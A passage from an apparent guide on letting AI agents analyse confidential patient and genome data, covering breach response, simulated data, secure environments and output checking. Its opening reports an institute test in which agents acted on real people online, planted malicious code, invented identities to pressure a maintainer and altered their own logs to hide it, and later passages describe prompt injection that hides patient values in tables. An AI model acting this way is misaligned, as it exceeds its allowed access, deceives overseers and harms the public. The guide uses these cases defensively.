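The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber security challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

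In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which is a strong reason to keep logs where an agent can't change them. AISI found no resulting harm.

Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. In several runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules. But some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

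AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it didn't think models trained to behave well clearly needed that instruction. The test therefore shows the danger of assuming that agents will follow an unstated rule, though it doesn't measure how often they break explicit ones. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries, and it is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

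AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the providers' filters, and the task was hacking. Few of those conditions apply when a researcher uses a commercial agent to plot gene activity. AISI has no clear indication of similar behaviour outside testing and can't yet estimate how likely it is.

Ordinary breaches may look more like the one in iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. A contractor for the Australian state of New South Wales uploaded names, contact details and some health information, and no agent was involved. The same network list would help here, because neither a person nor an agent can upload patient records to ChatGPT from a machine that can't connect to it.

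### After a suspected breach

Suppose that on Tuesday 6 April 2027 an alert shows the drug-count agent trying to contact an unknown address. The steps below draw on AISI's response and NIH's reporting deadlines. The laboratory is required to meet NIH's deadlines only for the genomes, but they are a reasonable default for the patient records if the hospital's agreement sets no deadlines.

| When | Who acts | What they do |
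|---|---|---|
| Within an hour | Security office | Stops the agent, revokes its credentials and disconnects the server without wiping it |
| The same day | Researcher | Reports what she saw to the principal investigator and data steward, and deletes nothing |
| The same day | Security office | Copies the log, transcript and memory files to protected storage |
| Within 24 hours of identifying a breach | Principal investigator and contracts office | Notify the data holder and check for other legal deadlines |
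| Within 3 business days | Security office and data steward | Report which data the agent opened, sent and could have reached |
| Before any restart | Everyone who signed the approval | Review the cause and decide whether the approval still stands |

The security office should stop the agent before checking whether the alert is serious. A false alarm delays the researcher by an afternoon, while a real leak can continue as long as the agent runs. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring detected it only because data were leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

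The investigators need to compare what the agent opened with everything it could have opened. If the log is complete, what the agent opened determines whom to notify. If entries are missing, the university should assume the agent opened everything it could, which for the drug count would still be only one column.

They should also check other sessions for the same fault. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and is arranging an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI found the Australian breach only because its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July prompted it to examine earlier activity.

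OpenAI's notice to Services Australia shows how a breach report can go wrong. The company had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency until 10 September, 29 days later. It wrote to an inbox for tips from the public, and according to Information Age, staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. In the email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in a later statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

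The heart laboratory can avoid the delay by recording the name and telephone number of the hospital's incident contact on the approval form. The laboratory's first notice should state which logs the investigators have checked and which they have not, because a finding of "no evidence" means little for logs that nobody has checked. If a later finding contradicts the notice, the principal investigator should correct it the same day.

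Before the agent runs again, the security office replaces every key the agent could have read and restores any altered files from a backup. The office then repeats the request that caused the alert and keeps the agent switched off until the network blocks that request.

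## Secure environments and simulated data for the most sensitive tiers

Limits on accounts and networks reduce what an agent can disclose, but an agent that analyses patient records still has to read them. A laboratory with Tier 3 or Tier 4 data can reduce that exposure by having the agent write code using simulated data, running a local model inside a secure environment, or having the organisation that holds the data run the analysis with its own agent.

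### Writing code on simulated data

*Protecting confidential data when using AI coding assistants* (Smith, Roff and Brown, August 2026), a guide for ecology and fisheries science, recommends developing an analysis on simulated data and then running it on the real data. Researchers in those fields hold confidential records such as exact fishing locations, but the method also suits patient records. Suppose the postdoctoral researcher wants to compare ejection fraction, the percentage of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, between patients on two drugs.

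1. She creates a simulated dataset with the same columns as the patient file, or a "fingerprint" that lists each column's type and range.
2. The agent writes and tests a script using only that material.
3. She moves the script to a secure machine with no AI tools.
4. She runs the script there on the real records.
5. If it fails, she adds an invented example of the fault to the simulated data, or describes the error to the agent without quoting any real value.

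An agent that works only with simulated data never has access to the real records, so a researcher can use a powerful hosted model. Even if the agent follows a hidden instruction to leak data, it can reveal only simulated patient records.

The main weakness of simulated data is that code can work on it and fail on the real file. Tam (2026), in *Verify and Protect Before You Trust*, a protocol for national statistical offices, warns that simulated populations can miss rare groups, complex relationships between variables, and irregularities such as coding errors. In the hospital's file, 1 patient in 200 has the rare heart condition. If the researcher simulates 200 patients at that rate, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them has it, in which case the agent would never test its code on that group. She can avoid this by adding 20 invented patients with the condition, and she can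 also add some reversed dates and missing values to test how the code handles irregularities.

More realistic simulated data can also be more revealing. If software copies the real file so closely that it reproduces the only patient born in 1961 with a rare condition, the simulated file discloses something about her. A fingerprint can also disclose information about individuals, because the highest and lowest values in a column belong to real people. Smith and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check simulated or summarised data for identifying detail before sharing them.

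### How real records can still reach the agent

The workflow protects patients only if no real values get back to the agent. Smith and colleagues consider accidental transmission the main realistic threat for most researchers. It can happen when a researcher pastes in an error message, or when her code editor sends its contents to an AI service automatically. The table pairs examples from their guide with equivalents for the heart laboratory.

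| What the agent receives | Example in the guide | Equivalent for the patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Console output | The first rows of a survey, with a name, postcode and vessel | The first six patients in the file |
| Error message | A duplicate-record error that quotes a vessel's identifier | An error that quotes a birth year, area and diagnosis |
| File path | A folder name that reveals the organisation, fishery and place | A folder named after the hospital and the rare condition |
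| Comment in the code | A note that the data track white sharks in New South Wales | A note explaining why the script leaves out one patient |
| Fitted model | A statistical model that stores the data used to fit it | A saved regression that contains patients' rows |

A fitted model is the easiest place to overlook sensitive data. In R, the statistics language the guide covers, some model objects keep a copy of their data even after the user removes the original dataset from the session. If a researcher saves a regression on the secure machine and gives the file to a hosted agent to plot, she may hand over thousands of records. She should export only the numbers needed for the plot, after checking them.

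Smith and colleagues cite a case in which approved researchers accidentally published UK Biobank health records alongside their code. A participant's birth month and year and the date of one operation were enough to identify that person.

The guide comes with confideR, an R package that helps researchers catch such leaks. At the start of a session, it checks for active AI tools and saved API keys, and warns the user if it finds a risk. Its confidential mode temporarily removes the keys and blocks some R packages that connect to AI services. It can also scan a script for sensitive names, file paths and commands that print rows. Other functions produce fingerprints and simulated datasets.

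The warnings from confideR are useful, but a session without a warning may still be unsafe. The package can inspect some settings in RStudio, a common editor for R, but finds only indirect signs of AI tools in other editors. The guide is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it does not measure how many leaks confideR catches. For stronger protection, Smith and colleagues suggest using two computers, one with the data and no AI tools, and the other with the agent and no real data.

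### The Five Safes when the analyst is an agent

A trusted research environment is a secure computing environment where approved researchers analyse sensitive data and only checked results may leave. An agent running there on a local model can detect faults in the real file, which removes the main weakness of simulated data.

Many of these environments assess risk with the Five Safes framework, which *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) traces to the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. The framework was written for human analysts, so each of its five questions needs to be reconsidered when the analyst is an AI agent.

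| Safe | Usual question | What changes with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is the intended use appropriate, ethical and lawful? | The agent may try analyses that nobody proposed, so the approval must name the task |
| People | Are the researchers qualified and committed to confidentiality? | An agent can't make a binding promise, so a named researcher must answer for it |
| Data | How detailed and identifying are the data? | The agent can quickly search and join everything it can open, so it should get only the columns it needs |
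| Settings | Does the environment prevent misuse? | The model, its tools, transcripts and memory must all stay inside |
| Outputs | Could the results reveal anything about a person? | The agent can produce far more results, so reviewers must consider them together |

The framework lets a data holder relax one control if it tightens others. A secure environment can offer detailed records partly because it vets its users, who risk their access and reputation if they misuse the data. Those risks do not deter an agent, so the environment should compensate with stricter limits on data and settings rather than assume that the researcher's training covers everything her agent does.

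Tam gives a formula for combining the five controls. If *P* is the chance of disclosure without controls, and *p₁* to *p₅* are the chances with each control alone, the chance with all five is *p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅ ÷ P⁴*. For example, if *P* is 10 per cent and each control alone reduces the chance to 2 per cent, all five together reduce it to 0.0032 per cent, or 1 in 31,250.

The formula is valid only if the controls work independently, which is doubtful for an agent. An instruction concealed in a data file could make the agent abandon the approved task and hide patients' values inside a results table. If that instruction defeats two controls, the remaining three leave a risk of 0.08 per cent, 25 times the formula's result. These percentages are illustrative.

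Tam points out that sending records to a hosted model breaches the terms of a governed data release. Strong results on four of the Five Safes can't make up for that breach, so the model has to run inside the secure environment.

### Can local models do the work?

*Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested eight local models as agents on 20 data-preparation tasks from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England since they were 14. The agents had to produce 102 variables, such as ethnicity and household income, from several rounds of the survey. Each model attempted every task three times, and the team compared its output with a dataset prepared by experienced researchers.

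The best model, Gemma 4 31B, fully completed 75 per cent of its runs, and the weakest model that produced usable output completed 38 per cent. None of the models fully completed the housing task, which depended on categories specific to the survey. Models the size of Gemma 4 31B can run on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

The errors matter more than the averages. The weakest usable model, Ministral 3 14B, coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of -1. The script ran without a warning, but the mistake changed one estimate from -£38.64 to £10.60. That estimate was the difference in income at 32 between people who had been in paid work at 19 and those who had not. The best model's data reproduced the correct results in all six regressions the team checked.

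These results probably overstate how well unsupervised agents would perform, because the main prompts explained the coding rules in detail. With shorter instructions, at most 63.1 per cent of the variables each model produced were correct, mostly because the models coded missing data differently. Nixon and colleagues expect researchers to use local models for first drafts that a person reviews.

Output checkers won't necessarily catch such mistakes, since they look for disclosure, not coding errors. Tam recommends checking AI-written code against something the AI did not produce. A second session with the same model can catch careless slips, but it is prone to the same systematic errors. The heart laboratory could have a colleague prepare 50 patients' records by hand and compare them with the agent's version.

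### Bringing models in and taking them out

Some secure environments don't allow such an agent at all. The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) runs a secure environment for data from long-term population studies and linked records. In its policy of 21 May 2026, it forbids researchers to bring in pre-trained or partly trained models, model weights or related training materials (UK LLC, 2026). Researchers may use AI methods inside the environment if the methods are scientifically appropriate, ethically approved and safe, but they may not take any model out.

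This effectively rules out agents, because a language model needs far more training than a research project could give it from scratch. Adding AI models to an approved project also requires ethics approval and ultimately a new application, so researchers should include the models in their first application.

The export ban addresses a clear risk, since a model can leak its training data and nobody can recall copies of the model. The import ban is harder to justify for a model with no outside connection, though a downloaded model can contain malicious code. Smith and colleagues mention that many people downloaded a fake copy of a popular privacy tool. The environment's staff could reduce this risk by testing and installing one approved model for all projects. UK LLC says it will review the policy and is likely to allow more material in.

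Other environments assess models individually. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) describes how Dementias Platform UK assesses a model's risk before considering its release. The platform has also developed secure hosting that lets others use a model without receiving a copy.

*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RELEASE-AI, a framework that covers a model's whole life in six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of its 28 statements specifies who is responsible for a step, such as the researcher or the environment's operator, and whether they must, should or could take it. For disclosure control, the framework sorts projects by how likely an attack is and how severe a leak would be. A small dosing model for one partner hospital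 could therefore need less scrutiny than a large, publicly downloadable model trained on genomes.

The framework matters to the laboratory only if it trains or adjusts a model on its data, because a ready-made model doesn't store patient records in its weights when it reads them during an analysis. The model's transcripts and memory files still need checking before they leave the secure environment.

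*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failed attempt to identify people from a trained model may mean only that the test was too weak. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1 record in 1,000. For a model trained on 8,000 patients, it would flag about eight by chance, so a real leak affecting three patients could easily go unnoticed. The people running the secure environment should know the smallest leak their test can detect before they rely on the result.

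### How two harmless tables reveal one patient

Tables and averages need checking too. Suppose an environment refuses any result that describes fewer than ten people. An agent requests the average ejection fraction of everyone in one postal area who takes a certain drug. Three days later, it requests the same average without patients who have a rare heart condition. Both results may cover more than ten people, but if only one patient in the group has the condition, anyone who knows the group sizes can calculate that patient's ejection fraction from the two averages.

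| Request | Patients | Average ejection fraction | Patients × average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: everyone in the area on the drug | 25 | 54.0 | 1,350 |
| Thursday: the same group without the rare condition | 24 | 55.0 | 1,320 |
| Monday minus Thursday | 1 | 30.0 | 30 |

Both tables pass the rule, but subtracting one from the other reveals that one patient has an ejection fraction of 30 per cent, a sign of serious heart trouble. A neighbour who knows that she has the condition and takes the drug could learn how ill she is. The agent could produce both tables without any bad intention, because comparing the averages with and without unusual patients is an obvious way to answer a researcher who asks whether those patients affect the result.

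A reviewer who sees only Thursday's table can't find this problem, so output checking has to cover the whole series of requests. An agent can easily produce 40 tables in a day, which makes 780 possible pairs. At 30 seconds a pair, a person would need six and a half hours to compare them, and would still miss disclosures that combine three or more tables.

Software can do most of this checking if the environment keeps a protected record of which patients each released table covers. The software compares each new request with earlier ones and holds back any table whose patient group differs from an earlier table's by fewer than ten people. The refusal should not give the exact number, because revealing that two groups differ by one person is itself a disclosure. More complex combinations of tables need further checks or added noise.

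The record must cover everyone who uses the dataset, because two researchers could each obtain one of the tables and compare them later. Brännvall and colleagues note that people can also get around query limits by using several accounts, and that withdrawing a service doesn't take back answers already given.

Rounding helps less than one might expect. If the environment rounds both averages to one decimal place, the patient's value still lies between about 27.5 and 32.5. Rounding to whole numbers widens the range to between 5.5 and 54.5, but an agent could narrow it again with more overlapping tables.

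Differential privacy protects patients more formally by limiting how much one person's data can change a result, usually by adding random noise. In this example, errors of three points in opposite directions would shift the result of the subtraction by 147 points and hide the patient's value completely. The noise also makes results less precise, especially for small groups such as the 40 patients with the rare condition. An agent could average the noise away by repeating its requests, so the environment has to set a total limit for all of them. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set values for this limit.

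### An analysis by the data holder's own agent

In September 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to keep outside agents away from the records altogether. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests four levels of access to scientific data. The table gives the names of these levels because their numbers don't match the data tiers used here.

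| Access level | Data | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Published research and public databases | Public interfaces and standard formats |
| Gated | Data shared within a consortium | Verified credentials for agents and central logs |
| Monetised queries | Companies' experimental results and research logs | Limits based on differential privacy, and proofs that don't reveal the data |
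| Confidential | Genomes and health records | Protected hardware, or methods that let several holders compute a result without pooling their records |

The patient records and genomes both belong in the confidential level. To use this data, the researcher's agent sends the data holder a "Request for Analysis" that describes a specific task and includes proof of the agent's credentials. The holder's system compares the request with uses it has already approved. A machine-readable data use agreement then checks conditions such as ethical permissions and payment. A person may also review the request.

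If the request passes, the holder's certified agent runs the analysis with the minimum access it needs and then shuts down. The result goes through a privacy review, with noise added where appropriate, before the researcher's agent receives it.

A version of this arrangement already exists, with people in the agent's role. Bailie and Gong describe how the US Census Bureau gave approved researchers simulated records from a survey of household income. The researchers used these records to write their code, and the bureau then ran it on the confidential data and reviewed the results. This example shows that a data holder can run analyses written by outsiders, but not that an agent can replace the staff who ran them.

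The DeepMind paper does not report a test of its proposal. It is unclear whether software can reliably check that an unfamiliar request fits an approved purpose, or who would certify the agents. The researcher also can't inspect the records herself, so she might not notice a coding error like the one that reversed the income result.

Prompt injection is another unsolved problem, because the holder's agent would have access to private data, read text from outside and communicate with outsiders. A malicious request could contain instructions to hide a patient's details in an ordinary-looking table. Under the session limit proposed for Tier 3 and Tier 4 data, a person would have to check and send each result, which would remove much of the speed the proposal is meant to provide.

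### Choosing between them for the laboratory

The table compares the three approaches on the available evidence. It is a judgement, since none of these sources tested them against each other.

| | Simulated data | Local model in a secure environment | Data holder's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure risk | Very low, if no real values get back to the agent | Low, if the model has no outside connection and staff check all outputs together | Unknown, and depends on request and output checks |
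| Analytical quality | Strongest models, but the code may fail on real data | Weaker models that can see and fix faults in the real data | Untested |
| Cost | A subscription to a hosted model | At least one suitable graphics card, plus the environment | High for the data holder, which must build and certify the system |
| Staff time | The researcher simulates data and runs each script | Environment staff install the model and check outputs | Probably little for the researcher, but more for the data holder |

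A single laboratory would struggle to justify setting up its own local model. If installing and testing one takes 80 hours of staff time and saves each project 5 hours, the laboratory recovers that time only after 16 projects. A university can spread the setup time over many groups.

For the patient records, simulated data are the best starting point. The drug count and the comparison of ejection fractions need short scripts, so running them by hand takes little time. The researcher can invent the data from the column names alone, which also suits contracts, such as NBER's, that prohibit putting restricted data into AI tools. If she instead fits the simulated data to the real records, she should first ask whether the hospital considers the simulated data derived from its own.

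She would have more reason to use a local model if the hospital sent years of inconsistent records with many unexpected codes. Finding each fault by hand and inventing an example for the agent could then take longer than approving the agent's plan and checking its work. The hospital's agreement would have to permit the model, and a reviewer would still check every table before it left the secure environment.

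The genomes need more caution, even with simulated data. NIH's limits cover anything derived from its controlled-access data, so the researcher should not send a hosted agent a fingerprint of the 2,000 genomes or a simulation fitted to them. She can use invented variants or openly available genomes instead. Open genomes are often the better test because neighbouring variants tend to occur together, and simple simulations miss this. She then runs the finished script herself on a system that meets NIH's security standard.

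If the researcher approves each action, a local agent could help with short tasks on that system, such as finding out why a script rejects one genome file. An agent run by NIH would suit longer analyses in principle, but only NIH could provide it, so the laboratory shouldn't plan its project around one.
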